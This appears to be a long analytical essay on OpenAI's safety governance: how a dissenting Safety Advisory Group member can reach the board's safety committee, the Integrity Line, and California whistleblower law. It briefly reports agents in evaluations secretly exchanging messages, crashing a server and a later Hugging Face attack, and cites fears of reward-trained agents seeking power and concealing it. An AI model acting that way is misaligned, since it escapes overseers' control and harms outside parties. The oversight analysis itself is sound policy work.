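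In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an earlier internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no. This is one witness's account, and Murati now runs a competing company, though she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust among*). If her account is right, a false statement got a model past a review, or nearly did. Under version 2, a chief executive would not need to claim that lawyers had approved skipping the review, because leadership can decide without the SAG.

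Some of these objections date from the Beta's first weeks. Press coverage in December 2023, a month after the board briefly removed Altman, focused on the directors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) is typical. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) correctly reported that the board held the veto, but its headline wrongly attributed that power to the safety team, which could only advise.

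In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi was pleased that the Beta let the board overrule a chief executive without having to fire one, but worried that the process treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way. thezvi proposed requiring four approvals for a risky launch, from the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board, and letting any of the four stop work in an emergency. The post drew a comparison with NASA's 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers could advise but not veto.

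Four vetoes may be too many, particularly if the people holding them also work for the chief executive. The proposal's distinction between launching and halting a model is more useful. The need for speed is a strong reason to let one person halt a model, but a much weaker reason to let one person launch a model over the SAG's objections, since few launches are emergencies. OpenAI's early guidelines for training runs already give several senior leaders a veto each, so it would be odd to call a veto unworkable for finished models.

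### Does version 2 guarantee anything?

Version 2 of the framework divided AI safety specialists, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily (Fortune, 2025). That September, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the document does not guarantee that any of its safety practices will happen.

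Their method comes from affordance theory, which studies how an object makes some actions easier and others harder. They labelled passages about OpenAI Leadership, the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) by whether each one allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action. Only "demand" and "refuse" describe rules that nobody can work around. They also compared OpenAI's tracked risks with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk, and found that OpenAI asks for evaluation of some risks in three of those kinds and none in the other 21.

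On the chief executive, they reached three main conclusions, and the text supports them unevenly:

| What Coggins and colleagues conclude | What version 2 provides |
|---|---|
| The chief executive can reject the SAG's safety advice | Correct. Leadership can "approve or reject" it |
| The chief executive can bypass risk evaluations | Doubtful. Leadership can decide without the SAG, but covered models still have to go through the tests |
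| The chief executive can deploy more dangerous models, especially if competitors do | Partly right. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, but only under conditions |

Under the conditions in the last row, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released or developed such a model, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Coggins and colleagues quote these conditions in a note but leave them out of their main finding. Leadership would presumably decide whether OpenAI had met them, so they constrain the chief executive less than they seem to. Still, they require a public announcement, which OpenAI does not promise when leadership simply overrules the SAG.

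The larger difficulty is the standard for a "demand". Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is only a PDF file, so nothing in it can force OpenAI to act, but the same is true of every voluntary company policy, including a much stricter one. They also label the filibuster clause a refusal, which, like a demand, is a rule that nobody can work around, even though the clause appears in the same PDF. Their tables leave out OpenAI's promise that High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, which a dissenter can cite even though OpenAI could break it.

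They wrongly wrote that Altman "currently co-leads" the SSC, an error that bears on the chief executive's independence from oversight. They cited a May 2024 announcement, but Altman had left the committee a year before their paper appeared (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who has evaluated AI models for the US government, to the committee.

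OpenAI has made real commitments in version 2 of its framework, but the chief executive usually decides whether it has met them. Coggins and colleagues recommend guaranteeing the SAG resources, time and independence, which is sound advice even if one rejects their claim that the framework guarantees nothing.

### The four-to-three case after the decision

In the invented case, the chief executive sides with the four members who trust the safeguards and approves a public launch. No rule entitles the three who wanted to limit the launch to vetted laboratories to a reply or another hearing. They can still ask the chief executive for reasons and check OpenAI's published explanation against what the SAG knew. If the explanation suggests that the safeguards caught every successful attempt, they can point to the one that raised no alert. They can also ask staff to run the missing test on banned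 users after the launch. OpenAI has committed to reviewing the safeguards if that test goes badly, and the three can then press for the fast track. They can raise the point again when the next model reuses the same protections, provided leadership has reappointed them by then. If they believe OpenAI has broken the framework or is implementing it badly, they can report that under the Raising Concerns Policy. They may hesitate to do any of this, since safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 warned that their firing would make colleagues afraid to speak up, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

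## What the board sees and when it can reverse a decision

OpenAI's directors can reverse a safety decision after the chief executive has made it. OpenAI gave them this power in the Beta and kept it in version 2, changing only how the sentence abbreviates "board". But in version 2 OpenAI cut most of the information that would help the directors decide when to use it.

### What reaches the directors

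In the Beta, OpenAI promised the board the Preparedness team's monthly report, which would cover test results, misuse, forecasts and any protective steps the team proposed. The board would also get a copy of each case that the Chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) forwarded to leadership, and suitable documentation "without needing to proactively ask".

Leadership or the SAG Chair could change how often the monthly report appeared, so a chief executive who found it inconvenient could have made it yearly. There is no public evidence of how regularly the team sent it.

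OpenAI left all of these promises out of version 2. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "will be given visibility into processes", and it can review decisions and require reports from OpenAI Leadership. The Beta had a similar clause in addition to the automatic reports. A director with visibility into processes could know how the SAG handles a Safeguards Report and never hear that three members objected to one. To learn more, the committee has to ask the person who made the decision, either the chief executive or a delegate.

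| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular report | Monthly, from the Preparedness team | None promised |
| Individual cases | The board gets a copy when leadership does | The SSC can review decisions |
| Documentation | Arrives without a request | The SSC can require it from leadership |
| Outside audits of test results | The board can request one | No such right for the board |
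| Power to reverse | The board | The board |

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published between the two versions, fills part of the gap. In it, the company promised that its leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would get regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release. If OpenAI still does all this, the directors may see nearly as much as OpenAI promised them in the Beta.

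The same announcement mentions "regular engagement with representatives from OpenAI's safety and security teams". These meetings may be the most useful part of the arrangement for a dissenter, because the briefings come from leadership, while here the board might hear from other staff. OpenAI has not published who attends the meetings or whether attendees can raise their own topics.

### Why the reports matter more than the power to reverse

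Suppose the SAG advises against a launch and the chief executive goes ahead. Under the Beta, the directors would already have the SAG's recommendation when the product launched, so any of them could notice the conflict. Under version 2, they would learn of it only if leadership told them or someone asked. The board could reverse the launch in either case, but under version 2 it may not know of a reason to do so.

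Under the Beta, automatic copies also meant that a SAG member who lost the argument did not have to bypass the chief executive, because the Chair had to send the case to the board anyway. Now somebody has to alert the committee, and any SAG member who does so is bypassing the chief executive, who decides on their reappointment.

OpenAI had a recent reason to write "without needing to proactively ask" in the Beta, which it published a month after the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported testimony from Helen Toner, one of the directors at the time. Toner had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things."

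The Beta would have helped a minority within the SAG less, because the Chair did not have to pass on the minority's objections. The minority's best hope was that the Preparedness team had the same doubts and included them in the monthly report.

OpenAI could send the committee only the cases in which leadership rejected the SAG's advice or the SAG itself was split. The power to reverse is most likely to matter in those cases, and there should not be many of them. There is some reason to send directors less, because they serve part time, OpenAI releases models far more often than it did in 2023, and an objection on page 60 of a monthly report is easy to miss.

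### How the committee got its powers

The SSC began as an advisory body that included the chief executive, Altman. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, its other members were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days and make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

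Altman sat on that committee, so a dissent about one of his decisions would have gone partly to him. But the employees on the committee also brought technical knowledge, and some would have known about a dispute firsthand.

In September 2024, OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman and the employees no longer sat on it. The committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. It had already reviewed the criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI released that month.

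Before OpenAI published version 2 of the framework, it had announced that the committee could delay releases. Version 2 does not mention this power, so a dissenter who reads only the framework will underestimate the committee's authority.

### What the California memorandum adds

In October 2025, OpenAI reached agreements with California and Delaware, as conditions of its restructuring, that turned the committee's powers from company policy into promises to two states. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*. But the California Attorney General's memorandum is stronger than version 2 on several points that matter to a dissenter.

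In version 2, the SSC reviews decisions and the full board can reverse them. But under paragraph 11 of the memorandum, the SSC can itself require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model has stayed within the risk thresholds. Someone who has lost the argument over whether a model has High capability can therefore still ask the SSC to stop the release on other grounds.

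The committee's grounds for intervening are also broader than the severe harms the framework covers. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. An employee worried about such effects has no obvious case to bring to the SAG, but the committee could take up the concern.

Paragraph 9 may be even more important. It commits the company and the OpenAI Foundation to a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under version 2, a launch goes ahead unless the board steps in. If the contract means that a launch must instead wait for the committee's approval, a dissenter with an unanswered question is in a much better position.

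OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether it works that way. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch story, said the committee had the final say on releases such as Astra. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), saw a "pretty active role" for it. Kolter described a milder role, telling O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than an approval right, but a company that knows the committee can halt a release has good reason to grant one.

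The committee's power over a model that OpenAI is still training or testing is less clear. It oversees development as well as deployment, but releases are the only thing the memorandum explicitly empowers it to stop. The broader approval right might cover a risky evaluation like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained which actions it counts as relating to safety and security.

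### Who can enforce the agreements

Only the Attorney General and OpenAI's nonprofit signed the California memorandum. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Employees are not parties to the agreement and have no evident right to sue over it. A dissenter can at most give the Attorney General information and hope the office acts on it.

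Delaware has its own commitments. Its Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if necessary and expected California to do the same. The station reported that the two offices would monitor OpenAI every quarter. California's memorandum provides for quarterly meetings with senior people from the company and two meetings a year with the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee. It schedules none with the SSC, so the officials who protect the SSC's authority may rarely hear from it.

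The states can insist that the SSC has the power to halt a release, but neither agreement obliges it to use that power. A committee that approved every launch over every objection would not breach paragraph 11. Paragraph 8 forbids the company's directors from putting profit ahead of the mission in a safety decision, so a court could consider whether they had done so, but it would need evidence of their motives.

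A written dissent could supply some of that evidence. If directors had received a specific warning and approved the launch anyway, an investigator could ask what in the mission justified their decision. California is already investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring.

### Two boards with mostly the same directors

Those critics object most to the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also direct the company. It adds that D'Angelo and Altman hold shares in Cerebras, a supplier that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California agreement. The shares give D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the SSC, little reason to favour any particular launch, but they do give him a stake in OpenAI's growth.

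The overlap also has advantages. Directors who sit on the company's board routinely hear about products, budgets and deadlines, but Toner's board apparently did not. A fully separate board might be more independent but know less, and it would depend even more on what the chief executive chose to tell it.

The agreements address the conflict mainly through rules about how directors should reason. Directors who sit on both boards must follow the mission-only rule for safety decisions and take yearly training on their separate duties, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. But the mission, ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, can support either side of a launch decision. A director who wants to release a model quickly can sincerely argue that people will benefit sooner. Anyone who dissents on safety should therefore explain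 who would be harmed and how, rather than assume that the duty to the mission settles the matter.

The overlap also affects how many of the company's directors a dissenter has to persuade. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, reversing a decision takes six votes, at least four of them from people who also sit on the company's board. The SSC has five members if everyone named to it since September 2024 is still there, and two of them sit only on the Foundation's board, so a majority of three would need just one company director. OpenAI has not published either body's voting rules, so this is only a rough guide, but the committee seems the better place to take an objection.

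### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano, the second director without a vote on the company's board, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and evaluated advanced models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer, as Kolter does, and in his government job he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

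Christiano's appointment gives the Foundation the second separate director that both states required by late October, though California's wording leaves some doubt. It refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which, read strictly, could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment may have been a publicity move, but still says it met the requirement.

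In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, written on the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) said he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He saw the problem as urgent for two reasons. AI systems may soon do all of the research needed to build better AI systems, which could speed up progress enormously within months. Companies also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described the figures as subjective beliefs that might not be stable.

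He wrote that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it met the challenge, and he offered the committee his expertise. He was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He also wanted outsiders to judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can check themselves.

This makes him likely to be receptive to a dissent about AI agents that escape their restrictions or mislead their testers. He has publicly accepted that developers may need to slow down, so he is unlikely to reject such a dissent merely because it would delay a launch. He won't necessarily side with every objector, though. His statement is about loss of control, and he might well find a particular set of safeguards against biological misuse good enough.

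### Does the power to reverse protect dissent?

The board's power to reverse a decision helps someone who loses an argument inside OpenAI only if the directors learn of the disagreement, learn of it in time, are able to judge it, and are willing to act. If each of these conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, all four would be met about 24% of the time. The true chances are unknown, and the conditions are not really independent, since directors who are willing to act will probably also ask more questions. Still, a fairly good board could fail a dissenter more often than not.

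The process is probably weakest at its first step, making sure the directors hear of the disagreement at all. Nobody has to include a minority view in the SAG's recommendation, and leadership does not have to pass one on. The memorandum entitles Kolter to everything the company's board regularly receives, plus any other safety information it gets. That stops leadership from telling the company's directors something and keeping it from Kolter, but it does not help if leadership tells neither. The Beta's monthly report will not resume unless someone reinstates it, and the team that wrote it may no longer exist.

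An employee can try to reach the directors without going through leadership. Some reports to the Integrity Line may reach them, and nothing in version 2 forbids writing to the committee, as a group did in an October 2026 letter. But no published rule requires the committee to reply.

Version 2 sets no waiting period between the chief executive's decision and the launch. If the SSC reviews major releases beforehand, as its announced power to delay them implies, it can act before any harm is done. Otherwise it may have to act afterwards. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work.

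The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show how quickly a problem can grow before a board can respond. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. Responders let a suspicious evaluation continue on 27 June, and agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these events before the attack. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

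A monthly report might have mentioned the messages in June if its writers had seen why they mattered. But it could easily have missed the ten days from 27 June to 7 July, when stopping the evaluation would have done the most good. When a danger develops within days, a dissenter needs to be able to reach someone by phone.

The committee's expertise has improved. Kolter was the only member who worked as an AI researcher until Christiano joined, and Nakasone knows cybersecurity from the military side. But the members all have other jobs, so they don't have time to check a Safeguards Report line by line. They would need staff who could rerun a test or interview the people who disagreed about it.

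Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he co-signed Not For Private Gain's update, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

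If the committee does lack staff, the Foundation can fix that. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to provide the employees and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Some outside staff would be better, because borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers and might hesitate to side with a dissenter against its chief executive.

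There is now some evidence on whether the directors would act. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, he said under oath that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and on many other occasions had held up a model by asking for more data "prior to final review", according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He added that there had been no pushback.

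This is encouraging for a dissenter. It shows that the committee does more than read reports, and the words "final review" suggest that it routinely looks at some models before release. It also suggests that the most realistic request is for one more test. Directors who would hesitate to overrule the chief executive may be willing to ask for a test, and the launch waits while somebody runs it.

Kolter did not reveal which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. It is also unknown whether a dissent from staff prompted either request, or whether the committee ever heard of a dissent and let the launch proceed. The lack of pushback could mean that leadership respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that leadership could easily accept. A delay that leadership agrees to is not a reversal, and there is no public record of the board using its power under the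 framework to reverse a decision that the chief executive wanted to keep.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority, and to publish the September 2024 resolution that defines it. It also asks for confirmation that the committee's contractual rights will survive a sale of shares to the public. OpenAI could answer these requests in the annual public report on its mission that the memorandum requires. Even a count of the objections that reached the committee, and of the launches it delayed as a result, would let staff judge whether the route is worth using.

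In the invented case, the three SAG members who wanted to limit the launch to vetted laboratories start at a disadvantage. The SAG recommended deployment and the chief executive agreed, so the outcome would not alert a director to a dispute. Under the Beta, the board would have received the Chair's case, perhaps without any mention of the three. Under version 2, the committee may get only a briefing from leadership. Their best chance is to get a single page to Kolter or Christiano before the final review. It should mention the successful attempt that raised no alert and the missing test of how easily banned users return, and ask the committee to hold the public launch until staff have run that test. The committee has made similar requests before. If the page arrives after the launch, the three will be asking the directors to withdraw a product that customers already use, and the directors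 will be much less likely to agree.

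## Reporting a safety concern through the Integrity Line

An OpenAI employee who has failed to persuade the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the chief executive can report a safety concern through the Integrity Line, anonymously if they wish. OpenAI's Compliance team runs the line and decides whether to escalate a safety report. California law limits that discretion by requiring OpenAI to share certain reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

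### From hotline to written policy

The earliest public mention of the line appears to date from 4 June 2024, when more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies published an open letter. The letter asked the companies to create anonymous ways to report risks and to promise not to punish staff who raised them. OpenAI replied that it already had "an anonymous integrity hotline", as Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) and Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

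OpenAI told a group of senators in July 2024 that it had introduced the Integrity Line that March, but OpenAI (2026) gives the date as April. In August, US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) asked Sam Altman how many reports had come in, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined any of the employees involved. Answers to those questions would still be the best evidence of whether the line works. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, found no performance figures in OpenAI's later policy and no commitment to report any.

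OpenAI published its rules for the Integrity Line in October 2024, before any other leading AI company published its own. A year later, xAI and Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that they had such policies but kept them private.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) divided concerns into two kinds. Investigators handled alleged misconduct, which included breaking company policies on AI safety, and some categories went directly to the board's Audit Committee. Concerns about business or policy choices, including product launches, went to "the appropriate teams who have responsibility" for the subject. An employee who thought a launch was unwise but could not name a broken rule would therefore have taken the concern to the people who had planned the launch. The policy did not mention the SAG or the board's Safety and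 Security Committee (SSC), although both existed by then.

Under the 2024 policy, OpenAI decided case by case whether employees who gave their names would hear the outcome, and it promised no feedback to those who stayed anonymous. The policy did protect anonymous reporters by forbidding staff to try to identify them.

### The January 2026 policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers safety concerns separately. It defines an AI Safety Concern as any good-faith concern that an OpenAI product, model or service could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Examples include gaps in testing or launch processes, weak protections against known misuse, and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says such concerns may reach the SAG or the SSC.

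This is an improvement for someone who has lost an argument about safeguards. Under the old policy, their objection was a complaint about a business decision, but it now fits one of OpenAI's own examples and might reach the board committee that can delay a release.

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside whistleblowing specialists and sent its criticisms to OpenAI, which replied that a revision was already under way. AIWI's preliminary assessment was that the revised policy fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. This is fairly modest praise, since AIWI also noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing to compare it with.

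### What happens to a report

OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary research and launch meetings, but they may go to Compliance at any time, either under their own names or through the Integrity Line. Both employees and contractors may use the policy.

Compliance can exchange messages with the author of an anonymous report through the line without learning the author's identity. OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata, such as technical traces of a connection, to identify the author. Compliance may ask for more facts or a meeting, and the author can refuse. OpenAI also promises to share the report only with people who need to know.

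Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject to establish whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the disputed decision with enough information. It does not ask the experts whether the decision was correct. If Compliance concludes that the right people are already dealing with the matter, the report goes no further. Otherwise, it may send the concern to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC.

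When the review ends, Compliance tells the person who filed the report. It may also describe the outcome "to the extent appropriate", but OpenAI does not promise to give reasons. Someone who reported a weak safeguard could wait months and then learn only that the review was over.

Reports of misconduct follow a stricter procedure:

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within 2 business days | No deadline |
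| Update | Within 30 days of the report, unless there are extenuating circumstances | No deadline |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI checks for them before assigning the case | No check mentioned |
| Method | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | Compliance consults experts, in a process "not considered a formal investigation" |
| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | SSC |
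| Later contact | For some cases, including retaliation, possibly 30 to 45 days after closing | None mentioned |

AIWI welcomed the new deadlines without mentioning that OpenAI sets them only for misconduct. An employee who reads AIWI's assessment could easily expect an answer about a safety concern within 30 days, though the policy doesn't promise one.

Because the Integrity Line has no deadline, it is a poor way to report something that is still happening, such as a model trying to escape its test environment. OpenAI has a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan for emergencies. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company detects incidents under that plan. The published framework doesn't include a number to call, so staff should ideally learn it before an emergency.

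### Reporting a breach of the framework

In section 5.1 of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance and to take corrective action if the report proves correct. The April 2025 text linked to the October 2024 policy, under which breaking a company policy on AI safety was misconduct. A reported breach of the framework would therefore have gone to investigators.

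The January 2026 policy fits that promise less well. OpenAI now lists noncompliance with the framework as an AI Safety Concern, a category that does not lead to a formal investigation. But it also lists "AI Safety Policy Violations" as misconduct, and defines them as breaches of law or intentional breaches of company policy. How OpenAI treats a breach may therefore depend on whether it was intentional.

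Suppose a team launches a new model without sending the SAG the Capabilities Report that the framework requires. If the team leader skipped the report to save a week, that is misconduct. If the team mistakenly believed that an earlier report covered the model, it looks more like an AI Safety Concern. The colleague who notices the missing report usually cannot tell which happened, and neither can Compliance until someone investigates. But OpenAI would have to choose a track before that investigation.

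Two good arguments support using the misconduct track even when the breach may have been accidental. First, OpenAI's general definition of misconduct covers conduct that violates any company policy, and intentional breaches of AI policies are only an example. Second, intent does not matter if the conduct broke the law. California requires OpenAI to comply with its own Frontier Governance Framework, so an employee who can point to a breach of the framework is alleging a breach of law.

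A report on either track can usefully cite section 5.1, because OpenAI has not withdrawn its promise to investigate. The company could reply that a short review by Compliance is an "appropriate" investigation, but the employee can still ask what Compliance found and whether anyone corrected it. The 2026 policy leaves an employee who merely disagrees with a decision better off than before, but may leave one who reports an accidental breach slightly worse off.

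### Why OpenAI does not investigate safety disagreements

OpenAI prefers that the people who built and tested a model settle safety concerns about it in normal discussion, mainly because evaluating and resolving a concern can be "a high context endeavor". Those people know things about the model that a compliance officer does not. OpenAI describes the additional channel as a way to bring concerns to decision-makers "for input and consideration". It also notes that people can disagree about safety in good faith, and that some who report a concern will remain dissatisfied.

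Much of this is sensible. An investigator who can trace a forged expense claim may not know whether a model refuses dangerous requests often enough. People probably also talk more freely when nobody is accused, and a tester can report a half-formed worry without alleging that a colleague did something wrong. Some filtering is also necessary, because the SSC's part-time members could not read every complaint about every model.

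Compliance has to rely on experts to filter reports, and AIWI could not tell whether those experts come from inside or outside the company. If they are insiders, only a handful of people may understand the safeguards, and some of them may have designed the safeguards or recommended the launch. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, so it could easily do the same for these experts.

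A complaint about the SAG can also go back to the SAG. That is reasonable if the complainant has new test results, which the group should see. It makes much less sense if the complaint is that the SAG Chair left an objection out of the recommendation, because the Chair would then help judge their own conduct. AIWI found no way to appeal the outcome and no direct path from the complainant to the SSC. OpenAI could fix much of this by letting complainants ask for their unedited report to go to the SSC's chair whenever it concerns the SAG or OpenAI Leadership.

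Compliance's test is also easy for leadership to pass. Under version 2, the chief executive can make every final decision, so the "right decision makers" have nearly always been involved. A dissenter will usually do better to argue that those decision makers lacked sufficient information. That argument is strong if the SAG's recommendation left out the minority's reasons, which OpenAI's rules allow.

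In the same policy, OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is true, since a SAG member can lose a vote because the other side was right. But most employees did not witness the debate, so they have little basis for judging it. A cautious employee could read the passage as advice to keep quiet, though a more determined one could use it as a list of things to ask about.

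### How far OpenAI's promise of protection goes

OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith. A report is in good faith if the person reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Retaliation includes cutting someone's responsibilities and deliberately isolating them. Removing a member from the SAG for filing a report would seem to count, though leadership could present it as the ordinary end of a term.

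AIWI warns that the policy may not give employees rights they can enforce in court beyond those they already have by statute. It recommends consulting an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious. It also cites research finding that people who report internally account for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most people try internal channels first and so would make up most of the cases even if going outside were just as risky. According to *Call on AI companies*, a campaign text urging the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, three-quarters of whistleblowers who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first raised the problem at work. Neither figure shows how likely an employee is to suffer for using an internal line. Still, OpenAI's dismissals of safety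 researchers in 2026 give staff a reason to take the lawyer's advice seriously.

Anonymity helps, but the details in a report can reveal who wrote it. For example, a detailed account of a meeting with seven attendees narrows the likely authors to those seven. The new policy does not repeat the 2024 ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. OpenAI may keep that ban in another internal document, but employees can no longer cite it from the published policy.

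### What California law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). OpenAI issued its new policy eleven days later. The act's whistleblower provisions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces as enacted, give some employees considerably more than the policy does.

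The strongest protections go to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a model escapes control, and harm from the theft of a model's weights. A SAG member or a tester who measures dangerous capabilities almost certainly qualifies. It is less clear whether a software engineer who happens to notice a problem does. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the wording is broad enough to cover most staff whose work relates to safety, but that a court may have to decide. The act does not cover contractors, although outside specialists often do safety testing.

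A covered employee may report two things. One is a violation of the act itself, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's published framework. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. For such a risk, a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen in one of three ways:

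1. The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. The model carries out a cyberattack, or commits an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The list of routes is narrow. The second route does not apply if criminals direct a model through a devastating cyberattack, because humans are controlling the model. A worry about how a chatbot affects its users' mental health would not qualify either, although it would be an AI Safety Concern under OpenAI's policy.

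Large developers, including OpenAI, must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these matters anonymously within the company. They must send the employee who made the report a monthly update on the status of the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

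The quarterly duty matters most for a dissenter at OpenAI because the company must show the directors any report that falls under SB 53, even if Compliance decides that the concern does not need escalating. The act refers to sharing "the disclosures and responses", which suggests that a count of cases would not be enough. It does not name the SSC, but if OpenAI regularly sends the reports to the company's board, the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, should also receive them under California's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI.

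OpenAI's policy contains neither of these commitments. AIWI found no monthly updates to the author, no quarterly reports to officers and directors, no annual notice of employees' rights under the act, and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this without mentioning it, and it must obey the act whatever its policy contains. But an employee who has read only the policy would not know to ask for a monthly update. It is also unclear how OpenAI decides which Integrity Line reports fall under the act, so the safest option is for the author to state in the report that it is a disclosure under SB 53.

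AIWI did find it encouraging that OpenAI lets all its staff use the anonymous line. This may mean that OpenAI treats everyone as a covered employee, or only that it found it simpler to run one line for everybody.

### Taking the concern to the state

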